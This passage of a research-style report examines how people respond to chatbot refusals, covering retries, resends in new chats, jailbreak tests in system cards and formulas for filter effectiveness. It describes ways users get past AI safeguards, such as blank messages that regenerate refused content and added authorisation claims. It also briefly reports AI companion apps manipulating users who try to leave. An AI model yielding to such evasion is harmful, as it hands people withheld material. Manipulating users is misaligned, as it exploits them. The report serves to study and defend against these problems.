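In this group, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank, compared with 1.3% after an answer. In every other group, at most 5.5% of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the chatbot produce another reply, and in the conversations Kireyev checked, that reply often contained what the chatbot had just refused to write. Of the messages with text, 78% retried or escalated.

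Heavy users seem to account for much of the effect. About three-quarters of the conversations came from people who appeared more than once in the sample, and one determined person can add many follow-ups. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different users, the estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. (The +7.0 comes from matched pairs and is the equivalent of the +8.2 in the table.)

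Sending a blank message is the closest equivalent in these logs to clicking through a browser warning, because it takes no thought and leaves the request unchanged. The increase came entirely from GPT-3.5-turbo's shorter refusals. A typical refusal from this model was only 62 characters long, so people lost little time by asking for another reply.

### Retries in a new conversation

Kireyev's method can't detect users who retry in a new chat. Deshmukh and colleagues could detect them because they connected prompts by their text. They identified 275,635 story requests in WildChat and grouped those that shared at least half of their three-word sequences. They then linked each prompt to the most similar earlier one in its group, which produced 24,291 "edit trees" showing how people revised a story idea.

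For 94.2% of the linked prompts, people had gone back to an earlier prompt, usually edited it, and sent it in a different conversation. A study that looked at one conversation at a time would have missed nearly all of the revisions.

The researchers found that, among sensitive prompts, 17% of those sent within two hours of a refusal were resends, meaning that the text was essentially unchanged. After an answer, 8% were resends, probably because people wanted another version of the story. Refusals therefore seem to roughly double resending. The researchers compared prompts from the same user, so the result doesn't just reflect some people being more persistent than others.

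The 17% is a share of the prompts people sent immediately after a refusal. It excludes people who gave up, so it doesn't mean that 17% of refusals led to a resend.

For the average user, about 36% of resends after a refusal succeeded. Among users who tried resending both in the same conversation and in a new one, 7% of resends succeeded in the same conversation and 28% in a new one. Both figures are below 36% because they cover only these users. In the same conversation, the earlier refusal is still in the model's context, which may make the model more likely to refuse again.

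People chose where to resend, so other differences may have contributed to the gap. For example, they might have opened a new conversation for requests they thought had a better chance. But the gap is large, and it is between attempts by the same people. Larsen's experiment also shows that models can change their decision on an identical prompt even without any conversation history.

Kireyev's method may therefore count some users as lost when they have only moved to a new conversation. In one matched pair, the same person probably sent the same prompt twice, since both copies came from the same internet address in the same month. GPT-4-Turbo refused it in one conversation, which then ended, and answered it in the other, which continued. The method counts the refused conversation as a loss, even if the user went on to the other one afterwards.

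Such pairs are common. In the three largest risky samples from WildChat, between 77% and 84% of the matched pairs came from a single internet address. So some of the apparent abandonment in those samples could be users resending prompts. Someone could estimate how much by linking the prompts across conversations, as Deshmukh and colleagues did, and recalculating Kireyev's figures.

### Evasion that starts before any refusal

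Users often try evasion before the model has refused any version of their prompt. Deshmukh and colleagues looked in each edit tree for the first prompt that tried to override the model's restrictions. In 83.1% of cases, it was the tree's opening prompt.

If this is right, reactance can't explain most evasion in these logs, and a politer refusal wouldn't have prevented it, because users can't react to a message they haven't seen. They may have learned to expect refusals from other requests, or copied a prompt circulating online. The researchers found many near-identical prompts from different internet addresses, although some probably came from one person using several networks.

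The 83.1% is probably too high, because the method works best when people make small changes to their prompts, and evasion often involves large ones. Suppose someone sends a one-line request, gets a refusal, and then adds a page of instructions meant to get around it. The two prompts would share so few words that the second would start a new tree and look like a first request.

This result is compatible with Kireyev's finding that 20% of returning users escalated after a refusal. Kireyev counted messages that followed a refusal, including those from users whose first prompt already attempted evasion. Most evasion could start with the opening prompt even if refusals lead some users to try harder.

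Persistence alone isn't a sign of evasion either. Among people who wrote both explicit and other stories, the trees for explicit stories were 1.78 times as large. They were still 1.54 times as large when the researchers looked only at trees without refusals, so rather than fighting refusals, people seem to have kept going mostly because they enjoyed the subject.

### What the logs leave out

The people in these logs had volunteered to share their chats with researchers, and many were enthusiasts or were testing the models. Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that WildChat also attracted people who wanted to send disallowed prompts anonymously. If so, the logs will show more evasion than logs from an ordinary chatbot. Someone using a chatbot at work under their own name has more reason to stop after a refusal, but also more reason to rephrase if they need the answer for their job.

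The newest model in Kireyev's analysis is GPT-4.1-mini, with conversations up to July 2025. Chatbots have changed since then. If our security engineer's request triggers a classifier today, Anthropic's app may pass it to a weaker model, and the engineer will get an answer along with the notice. People could be less likely to leave after that than they were after a flat refusal from GPT-4 in 2023, but these logs can't be used to test that.

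The logs also contain little information about why users made their requests, so the researchers couldn't tell which users had a legitimate purpose. The 36% success rate for resends therefore includes both users who got something harmless and users who got something the filter was meant to withhold.

Silence is even harder to interpret, and it was by far the most common response. A user who stopped writing may have heeded the refusal, run out of time, or got the material from another company's chatbot (displacement). *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) had the same problem with shopping advice. In 49 of its 67 cases, the user wrote nothing relevant after the advice, and the study counts those outcomes as unknown instead of assuming that nobody bought anything.

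People also stop writing when they are satisfied. Someone who asks for a joke and gets a good one may have no reason to write again, and Kireyev's measure does not distinguish that person from someone who left in anger. Refusals could therefore harm people's experience more than the drop in messages suggests.

Users who leave a conversation haven't necessarily left the service. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot in which about 45% of the people who stopped using it for good had experienced only one failure beforehand. That doesn't prove the failure made them leave, and a bank's customers can phone the bank instead. A company would have to follow the same accounts for months to find out whether refusals make people leave for good. It could also ask some users why they were leaving, as Reeder and colleagues did with people who had just seen a browser warning. However, users who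 had already closed the page wouldn't see the question.

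## Messages shown to people who seek forbidden material or write abuse

People who see a phishing warning usually want to keep their passwords safe, but someone who asks a chatbot for working malware may want exactly what the filter withholds. Chat logs rarely show which users want such material. Some evidence about these people comes from criminologists, who have tested messages on people looking for illegal or nearly illegal pornography, and from internet companies, which have tested prompts on people about to post abuse.

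### Trials with a decoy website

Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor at the University of Tasmania, ran three randomised trials with colleagues. They had an agency build a working website about men's fitness and advertised it to young Australian men on social media. The site also carried fake advertisements for pornography. When a visitor clicked on one, software randomly sent them either straight to the pornography site's entry page or to a full-screen warning first. Anyone who then clicked "enter" saw a notice that the site was down for maintenance. The visitors didn't know they were in an experiment.

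*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reports the first trial. The researchers advertised "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who look younger. For legal and ethical reasons, they used it as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, lists the four warnings they tested. Two were about the law: "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users" and "Viewing this material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest". The other two were about harm to the viewer or to the women shown. CrimeSolutions based its review on the message about arrest.

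The second trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version added a short cartoon of police arresting a man for doing so. The third trial, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), again used barely legal pornography and compared a deterrent message with therapeutic ones, like those charities use to encourage people to get anonymous help.

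| Trial | Message | People | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 100 | 73% |
| 2021 | Police may track users | 81 | About half |
| 2021 | Viewing may lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| 2022 | None | 102 | 60% |
| 2022 | Sharing is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| 2022 | Sharing is a crime, with cartoon | 249 | 38% |
| 2024 | None | 100 | About 75% |
| 2024 | Deterrent, with image | 117 | 35% |
| 2024 | Therapeutic | 120 | About 40% |
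| 2024 | Therapeutic, with image | 137 | 47% |

All the messages in the table stopped a substantial share of people. Some people may have left because of the interruption rather than the message's content, since the control groups saw no extra page. Including a group that saw a neutral full-screen page would have separated these two effects.

The second trial also suggests that the text warning mostly stopped casual visitors. Of the 177 people who saw it, 98 continued to the entry page, and 78% of those clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the people who reached the entry page in the control group. The people who got past the warning were therefore keener than average. Many of the visitors probably were casual, since they had come to a fitness website and fewer than 2% of them clicked on the advertisement.

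The researchers didn't see what visitors did after leaving, so the trials can't show whether people who left went to real pornography sites instead, which were easy to find with a search. The researchers also removed repeat visits from the same internet address, so the results don't show whether people who turned back tried again the next day.

### Search engines and Pornhub

In July 2013 the British prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to act against child sexual abuse material. By November both had announced that they were removing it from their search indexes, filtering results and showing warnings. *Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) tracked 72 search terms closely associated with the material and found that their use on Google fell by 67% in about a year. Searches for adult pornography stayed steady. It's unclear how much of the fall the warnings caused, because the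 companies changed several things at once and the plans were in the news from July, when the fall began.

Steel also checked whether people had moved their searches elsewhere. Yandex, a Russian search engine, hadn't introduced similar controls, and searches for the same terms there neither rose nor fell. That is good evidence against a mass move to Yandex, but Steel couldn't measure a move to the dark web (sites that people reach through anonymising software) or to file-sharing networks. Some people may also have stayed on Google and changed their wording. About 20% of the most popular terms had changed between 2009 and 2014, and anyone who switched to a term that wasn't on Steel's list would appear to have stopped searching.

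Pornhub began showing a warning in the UK in early 2021 to anyone whose search suggested an interest in abuse material. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot with scripted answers that referred people to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined a year of data in which about 2.2 million browsing sessions triggered at least one warning. Of those sessions, 82% triggered only one. In 5,637 sessions, people kept searching for the material however many warnings they saw.

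The 82% may not be an effect of the warning, because many people might have searched only once without it. The study had no control group and no data from before the warning began. It also counted sessions rather than people, so someone who came back on another device or in a private window counted as new.

The chatbot may have helped a little. Searches that triggered the warning made up 0.101% of all searches in July 2021, before reThink launched, and 0.080% in July 2022. When Pornhub switched the chatbot off in July 2023, the share was 0.088%. But these figures come from different years, and the 2023 share was still well below the 2021 share, so something else must also have changed. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information about the helpline, 490 clicks to its website and at least 68 calls or chats.

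Scanlan and colleagues found that people who came to Pornhub and immediately searched for abuse material usually stayed after the warning and watched legal videos. The researchers couldn't tell whether these users later went to another site. Some may have concluded that Pornhub didn't have what they wanted.

### Two large tests from 2025

Google has shown a message above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material since 2013. Until February 2025, the message was mostly about how to report the material. Google then replaced it in several countries with one about the consequences of looking for the material and where to get confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that got the new message with five that had no message before or after. The new message reduced the share of sessions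 with another such search by 3.8 percentage points (95% range 2.6 to 5.0), in addition to any reduction from the old one.

Google didn't choose the countries at random, and the researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change. The arrest of a well-known former politician in Denmark, one of the comparison countries, also made the effect harder to measure, because many people there probably searched for the subject once out of curiosity. Only 0.73% of sessions with the new message included a click on an offer of help.

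Umbach and colleagues point out that, in Google's logs, a user who gave up looks the same as one who switched to Tor, the browser most people use to reach the dark web.

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports the other test, which studied people already using Tor. Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, blocked more than 3 million searches for abuse material over 140 days and showed a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. In a randomised comparison, every message with a theme got more clicks on the link than a neutral message, and one about harm got the most. The overall click rate rose from 8.7% before the campaign to 15.7% during it, though that comparison wasn't randomised.

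Clicking a help link doesn't mean the person stopped searching. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a companion report from the Finnish child protection organisation Protect Children, adds a survey of more than 6,000 people who had looked for abuse material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The figure combines two very different outcomes, and respondents may have exaggerated both.

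### Legal risk, harm or an offer of help

Only some of these studies can show which content works best.

| Comparison | Randomised? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal risk or no message (Prichard and colleagues, 2022) | Yes | Fewer people tried to enter the site |
| Deterrent or therapeutic message, both with an image (Prichard and colleagues, 2024) | Yes | 35% and 47% tried to enter |
| Themed or neutral message (Ó Ciardha and colleagues) | Yes | A harm message got the most clicks for help |
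| Consequences and help, or reporting (Umbach and colleagues) | No | Slightly fewer people searched again |

The deterrent message did better than the therapeutic one with an image, but with groups this small the 12-point gap could be due to chance. The therapeutic message without an image came closer to the deterrent one. The harm message on Ahmia did best on a different measure, clicks for help, and the message that leads the most people to seek help isn't necessarily the one that stops the most people from searching.

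An earlier study that Umbach and colleagues describe supports this distinction, though it measured people's opinions rather than their behaviour. People who ranked hypothetical messages expected those about illegality and harm to be best at stopping searches, and those that reduced distress and built confidence to be best at getting people to seek help.

### Prompts to reconsider an abusive post

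Prompts shown to people who write abuse are more like AI refusals than the pornography warnings are, because the user can reword the message. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested such a prompt on Twitter. Over six weeks, 219,052 people wrote at least one reply that an algorithm classified as offensive. Twitter showed a random half of them their reply before posting it, with buttons to post, edit or delete it.

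OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news sites, had tried something similar in 2020, using Google's Perspective software to help detect abuse. Inquirer's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?* quotes one of its messages, which began "Let's keep the conversation civil." The company gives its own account in Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of "nudges" in online discussions* and covers a larger group of sites in Lang's *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to "Nudges"*.

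| What people did after the prompt | Twitter, 2021 | OpenWeb, 2020 | OpenWeb, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted it unchanged | 69% | 36% | 30% |
| Edited it | 22% | 34% | 33% |
| Gave up | 9% | 12% | 21% |
| Tried to repost it, for example after refreshing the page | Not reported | 18% | 16% |

The difference may be partly due to what happened to people who ignored the prompt. Twitter published their reply, whereas OpenWeb sent the comment to moderation, which could still reject it. OpenWeb's users therefore had more reason to change something or look for a way round.

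Many edits didn't make the reply kinder. When Katsaros and colleagues read 100 edited replies, 37% were milder than the original, 23% were essentially unchanged, 18% disguised a swearword, for example with asterisks, and 3% were more offensive. If those shares hold for all edits, about 8% of prompts led to a milder reply and 4% to a disguised swearword. Some people may have thought asterisks made the reply more polite. They may not have been trying to evade the prompt, since anyone could post the original with one click.

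According to Simon, 54% of the comments that OpenWeb's users edited after a prompt no longer qualified for automatic rejection by its filter. These made up about 18% of all the comments that triggered a prompt. Some may still have been insults that the filter no longer recognised, since one commenter in Simon's examples got an insult through by putting spaces between its letters.

Twitter's randomised design provides better evidence of the overall effect. People in the group with prompts posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, and their total replies didn't fall. They were also less likely to write another offensive reply later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people wrote at least two offensive replies, and 12.9% fewer wrote at least five. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone took their insults to another platform.

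People who went on to receive five or more prompts were as likely to cancel their first flagged reply as people who received only one (11%). Each further prompt had less effect, as habituation would predict. People who often write abuse may just be short-tempered rather than determined to publish it.

The timing of a message may matter too. Celadin (2024) showed 4,081 people either one of seven messages promoting civility or no message as they entered a simulated social media feed. None of the messages significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content. Twitter's prompt appeared later, just as someone was about to post. However, Celadin's experiment also measured a different behaviour, so timing may not explain the different results.

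### What carries over to AI refusals

A well-written refusal notice could probably discourage some people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous out of curiosity. They resemble the visitors to the fitness site, who clicked on an advertisement on impulse and often turned back at the first obstacle. The same notice would probably do much less to stop someone who has spent an hour on a prompt to get round the filter. Users write nothing more after most refusals, which fits with many of them being only curious, but plenty of those users never wanted anything harmful.

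The decoy trials also gave people only two choices, to continue or leave. Chatbot users can reword their request, and the abusive-post experiments show that some people will reword what they wrote to disguise it. Disguise works especially well for an insult, because readers still recognise it. A request for malware is harder to disguise, because the model has to understand it well enough to give a useful answer.

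A threat of detection will deter only people who believe it. Prichard and colleagues took great care to make the warning in their second trial believable. It carried the endorsement of Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a government office, and a logo for fictitious security software. Clicking the logo led to a convincing page about the product. The researchers also cite a 2011 study in which teenagers thought the warning "police may be called" less effective than adults did, perhaps because the teenagers knew more about technology and doubted the threat. None of the trials compared a believable threat with an unbelievable one, so the importance of belief is a reasonable assumption and not a measured effect.

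An AI company can credibly warn that repeated attempts may lead to a review, because it often knows who holds an account and can suspend it. If users try again several times and nothing happens, they will stop believing the warning. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no account to lose. Ahmia's users also had good technical reasons to feel anonymous, yet the content of the warning still affected how many clicked for help, so a message can work without relying on fear of being caught.

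Threats can also upset people whose requests the filter flags by mistake. Some people who contacted Stop It Now after a warning were terrified that they would go to jail, and one person told the chatbot that they had searched for a word by accident. Others were angry, which could be reactance, and some rang the helpline only to ask staff to remove the warning. If most refusals in a category go to people with harmless requests, a warning about the police would frighten or insult many users to deter a few. Such a warning makes more sense for requests that are rarely innocent, such as those for sexual images of children.

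An offer of help is the safer message if the filter makes a mistake, but it has to match the request. A helpline suits someone who is worried about their sexual interests or thinking about self-harm. There is no obvious equivalent for a criminal who wants malware, and a security engineer blocked by mistake would be confused by a referral to counselling.

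## Measuring whether a filter works when users push back

The decoy trials counted how many people turned back. AI companies usually publish a narrower figure, the share of prompts on a fixed list that a model refuses or answers safely. They report it in the system card, which describes a new model's abilities and risks. This figure can't show what happens when someone gets a refusal and tries again, because the test has no users.

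### What system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a typical test. OpenAI collected conversations based on difficult examples from real use and measured how often the model's responses followed OpenAI's safety policies. It built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It tested the model without the classifiers that check requests and answers in the finished product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, includes the same kinds of test.

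Other tests measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Some of that gap may come from how the prompts were chosen. In a similar test in the system card, AI "attacker" models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to score lower. Half of the prompts in that test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, so Astra's high score there didn't come only from having seen the same attacks before.

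For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused benign ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows why both figures matter. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

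The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't check. A test that sends each harmful prompt once will miss this weakness if the prompts don't include such a claim, which a real user could add after a refusal.

### From block rate to effectiveness

A better measure compares what people obtain with the filter and what they would have obtained without it:

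effectiveness = 1 − (harmful requests fulfilled with the filter ÷ harmful requests fulfilled without it)

Epidemiologists measure vaccine effectiveness the same way, by comparing infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. An effectiveness of 100% means the filter prevented every harmful request from being fulfilled, and 0% means it made no difference. A request counts as fulfilled if the person gets the material by any route, including a second attempt or another company's chatbot.

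Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to a chatbot that would fulfil them all if it had no filter. The percentages below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| What happens | Requests | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses the request | 100 | 100 |
| The filter blocks the request | 900 | – |
| The user retries (60% of 900) | 540 | – |
| The retry succeeds (30% of 540) | 162 | 162 |
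| The request is still unmet (900 − 162) | 738 | – |
| The user gets the material elsewhere (20% of 738) | 148 | 148 |
| Total | 1,000 | 410 |

The filter blocks 90% of the requests, but 410 of the 1,000 people still get what they wanted, so its effectiveness is only 59%. The general formula for this example is

effectiveness = b × (1 − r × s) × (1 − d)

where b is the share of requests that the filter blocks, r is the share of blocked requests that users retry, s is the share of those retries that succeed, and d is the share of unmet requests that people fulfil elsewhere. With the figures above, that is 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.8 = 0.59.

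The assumed success rate for retries is close to what Deshmukh and colleagues found for resends in older chat logs. The assumed retry rate is much higher than the roughly 7% in Kireyev's data, though those data don't include retries in new conversations. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| The filter blocks 99% of requests instead of 90% | 65% |
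| Users retry 7% of blocked requests instead of 60% | 70% |
| 10% of retries succeed instead of 30% | 68% |
| Nobody gets the material elsewhere | 74% |
| People fulfil half of their unmet requests elsewhere | 37% |

Raising the block rate to 99% cuts the requests the filter misses from 100 to 10 but adds only six points to effectiveness, because most of the people it newly stops can still retry or leave. In practice these numbers would change together. A better classifier would probably catch more retries too, while a stricter one might send more people to other services.

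The example also treats every fulfilled request as equally harmful. If the material people find elsewhere is half as useful to them, the 148 requests count as 74 and effectiveness rises to 66%. A company should calculate effectiveness separately for each kind of request, because one successful request for help with a biological weapon could do more harm than thousands of requests for rude jokes.

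### Finding out what would happen without the filter

The number of requests that would be fulfilled without a filter is hard to observe, because a company can't responsibly switch its filter off for the public. It also can't assume that every blocked request would have succeeded, since the model might have failed at some of them anyway. If the model could have satisfied only 800 of the 1,000 people without the filter, and 410 still got what they wanted with it on, the filter's effectiveness would be 49% rather than 59%.

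Testers can measure part of this before a model's release. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested versions of one model with full safeguards, with the biological classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). On a test about evading biological screening, an early version without the classifiers rarely refused, although earlier models tested the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request in the test.

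The versions with full safeguards refused every time, so the finished product's refusal rate would have been 100% both before and after the correction. Only the comparison showed that the classifiers had been responsible for nearly all the refusals on that test. But the testers' prompts can't show how many members of the public would have tried again or gone elsewhere.

### What repeated attempts do to a refusal rate

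If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This table shows how quickly a small failure rate can grow. The first two rows use the share of cybersecurity jailbreaks that GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra did not refuse.

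| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 41% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 8.5% | 36% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

The formula assumes that every prompt has the same 8.5% chance of defeating Astra, but 8.5% is an average across many prompts. Astra may refuse most of them every time and answer a few often, so not everyone who tries 20 times has an 83% chance of success.

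Suppose a filter always blocks 80% of harmful requests and blocks the other 20% half of the time. On average, one attempt in ten succeeds. With p = 10%, the formula greatly overestimates how often people would succeed by retrying, because retrying never gets the always-blocked requests through.

| Attempts per request | Formula's prediction | Requests that really succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
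| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |

However many times people try, at most 20% of requests can succeed, because the filter always blocks the other 80%. The success rate also falls from the first attempt to the second, because some of the easier requests have already succeeded. After the first attempt, 900 of 1,000 requests are still blocked, and 800 of those will never succeed. Only 50 of the 900, or 5.6%, will succeed on the second attempt. Larsen's experiment suggests that real models behave somewhat like this, since most prompts got the same kind of reply every time and a minority got a mixture.

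The formula can also underestimate a user's chance of success, because someone who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the fifth attempt than on the first. But a company may also become stricter with someone who keeps trying. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so their chance of success should fall.

OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test measures persistence directly, so it doesn't need the formula. Automated attackers read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The card plots the pass rate against n, which is more informative than a single refusal rate.

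This tests the worst case, because the attackers don't get bored and OpenAI ran the test without the product's classifiers. To estimate how often the public would succeed, a company also needs to know how many attempts people make. In the example above, suppose 70% of users try once, 25% try twice and 5% try ten times. The overall success rate would be 0.70 × 10% + 0.25 × 15% + 0.05 × 20%, or just under 12%, compared with 10% if everyone tried once. The persistent 5% barely change the average, but they may include the people the company most needs to stop.

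### Counting attempts, requests or people

Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one faulty site and visits a second one nine times. Her click-through rate is 50% if the browser remembers her decision to proceed and 90% if it doesn't. Retries can distort an AI filter's block rate in the same way. Suppose one person sends a harmful request, gets a refusal and gives up, while another gets nine refusals and then an answer. The filter has blocked 10 of 11 attempts, or 91%, but has stopped only one of the two people. If the second person had needed 99 refusals before getting the answer, the block rate would have been 99% with the same outcome.

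The total number of blocks is even easier to misread. In the example with 1,000 harmful requests, the filter blocks 900 first attempts. If each user who retries sends one more message, the filter blocks 378 of the 540 retries and lets 162 through. The company's count of blocked messages rises 42%, from 900 to 1,278, while the number of requests stopped on this service falls from 900 to 738.

This makes some of the companies' claims hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Better detection could explain the whole increase, but the count would also rise if more people attempted attacks, blocked users retried more often, or the filter stopped more legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users.

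A company can also count sessions. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to a weaker model, according to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. If every session had an independent 5% chance of a switch, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one. Switches are probably spread much less evenly. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of Fable 5, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be accurate because most sessions involve neither subject.

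The outside testers also disagreed about how to score questions that Fable 5 declined and a weaker Claude model answered. Artificial Analysis included the weaker model's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. In another test, the software recorded the switch to the weaker model in a separate log entry rather than in the response, so anyone who looked only at the responses could have missed it.

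Those testers were measuring ability, but the same problem arises when measuring a filter. If Fable 5 declines to help with an attack and a weaker model then gives useful instructions, a log may show a successful block even though the attacker has what they need. The company should grade the answer that reached the user, whichever model wrote it.

### Displacement between models

A company can see retries on its own service if it looks for them, but it can't see what people do on other services. In the worked example, effectiveness would be 74% if nobody got the material elsewhere and zero if everybody did. The company could conclude from its own logs only that the true figure lies between the two.

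*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) provides some evidence that refusals affect which models people choose. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena, to fit a discrete choice model, which infers what people value from the options they pick. The model covers both whether people send risky prompts and which AI they prefer when some AIs refuse.

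Proprietary AI models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but they refused more often. Kireyev and Vitorino found that these refusals allowed lower-quality open-source models to compete effectively for users with risky prompts. This means d depends partly on other developers' rules. A company that makes its filter stricter may prevent less additional harm than it expects, because some blocked users will settle for a slightly worse model that answers.

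A rule requiring every developer to refuse the same requests could reduce displacement. If it lowered d from 20% to 5% in the worked example, effectiveness would rise from 59% to 70%. But Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that uniform rules could further concentrate the market in proprietary models, because users would lose one of the main reasons to choose open-source ones. The rule would also be hard to apply to models people have already downloaded.

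The study can't supply a value for d. Visitors to LMArena see two answers side by side and can easily choose the other model's, whereas someone who leaves a chatbot has to find another one and perhaps pay for it. Many of the prompts the study counts as risky may also be harmless. Estimating d directly would require data from outside the company's logs, such as from a panel of volunteers who share their activity across several services. A cheaper approach would be to adapt Steel's check on whether searches had moved from Google to Yandex, but this would miss anyone who moved to a service the researchers weren't watching.

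Companies may reasonably argue that they aren't responsible for what other companies' models do, so a company measuring its own contribution to harm can leave displacement out and report 74%. A government deciding whether to rely on filters needs the lower figure, which counts displacement, because a victim is no better off if the attacker got help from a different chatbot.

### Why satisfaction and retention are bad targets

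Satisfaction ratings and user retention both favor giving people what they ask for, as did the voters in Pasch's study. A company might be tempted to judge its filter by these measures because it's easier to measure whether users are happy than whether they mean harm.

A filter can also score well on retention because it fails. Measured only by whether users kept writing, GPT-3.5-turbo had the best result in Kireyev's data, but many of its users were resending refused requests, often successfully. A filter that reliably stopped those users would have scored worse, because they would have had less reason to stay.

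Kireyev designed his method to measure what refusals cost a business, and he warns that someone could misuse it to increase engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests. More engagement doesn't always serve users, even when their requests are harmless. Kireyev cites experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companion apps sent emotionally manipulative messages to users who tried to say goodbye, which kept them talking longer.

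These measures still have some use. If many verified security engineers leave after refusals, the company learns something about its over-refusals. Pooling them with everyone else is a problem because an engineer leaving in frustration probably means the filter has failed, while the same behavior from a person looking for malware may mean it has worked.

The number of blocks would be an equally bad target, because a company could raise it by refusing more harmless requests.

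### A better way to measure

To find out whether its filter works, a company could track each user's attempts to get the same thing, from the first request until the user succeeds or stops.

Linking those attempts across conversations matters because most people who revise a prompt do it in a new chat. Deshmukh and colleagues linked prompts by their wording, since WildChat has no accounts. Two of them checked 100 pairs of prompts by hand and agreed with the method every time. Internet addresses were less reliable because one person may use several, so the researchers merged addresses that sent nearly identical prompts. This can wrongly merge strangers who copied the same prompt from a forum. A company with user accounts could link attempts more accurately, although some people have more than one account.

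It would then have to stop a few heavy users from dominating the results. The median user in Deshmukh's data had one edit tree, while the busiest had 5,560, or 23% of the total. Heavy users also make results look more precise than they are. When Kireyev allowed for repeat users in the GPT-3.5-turbo group, the margin of error grew more than sixfold, so the group's 29,936 conversations were about as informative as 700 independent ones. Automated traffic and professional testing need separate treatment too. Akhawe and Felt removed a small number of Chrome installations that they believed belonged to web crawlers or malware researchers, and AI companies employ testers to send harmful prompts.

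Labelling intent is the hardest part. Reviewers could read all of a person's attempts and mark them as harmful, harmless or unclear. They shouldn't see which messages the filter blocked, or they may assume that blocked users meant harm and so confirm the filter's decisions. The company could publish two sets of results, one counting the unclear cases as harmful and the other counting them as harmless. Because harmful users are rare, even a small error rate among reviewers could fill the "harmful" group with harmless people, just as most of the messages an accurate filter blocks can be harmless.

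Users whose purpose a company has already checked would provide a useful comparison. Anthropic gives such users a version of its model with looser safeguards. It could run the stricter classifier on their requests without acting on the result, and count how many the classifier would have blocked. Vetted professionals aren't typical users, but they are among the people these filters inconvenience most.

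### Testing the notice while keeping the filter fixed

A company can compare refusal notices by randomly assigning each user to one version, while the filter makes the same decisions for everyone. Randomising the refusals themselves would mean answering some risky requests. The company should assign versions by user rather than by message, because someone who sees two different notices for the same request may try again just to find out why.

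Such an experiment would also separate the effect of a refusal's wording from the effect of refusing at all, which Kireyev's method can't do because his estimates combine the two. It wouldn't measure how well the filter itself works, because every group would have the same filter.

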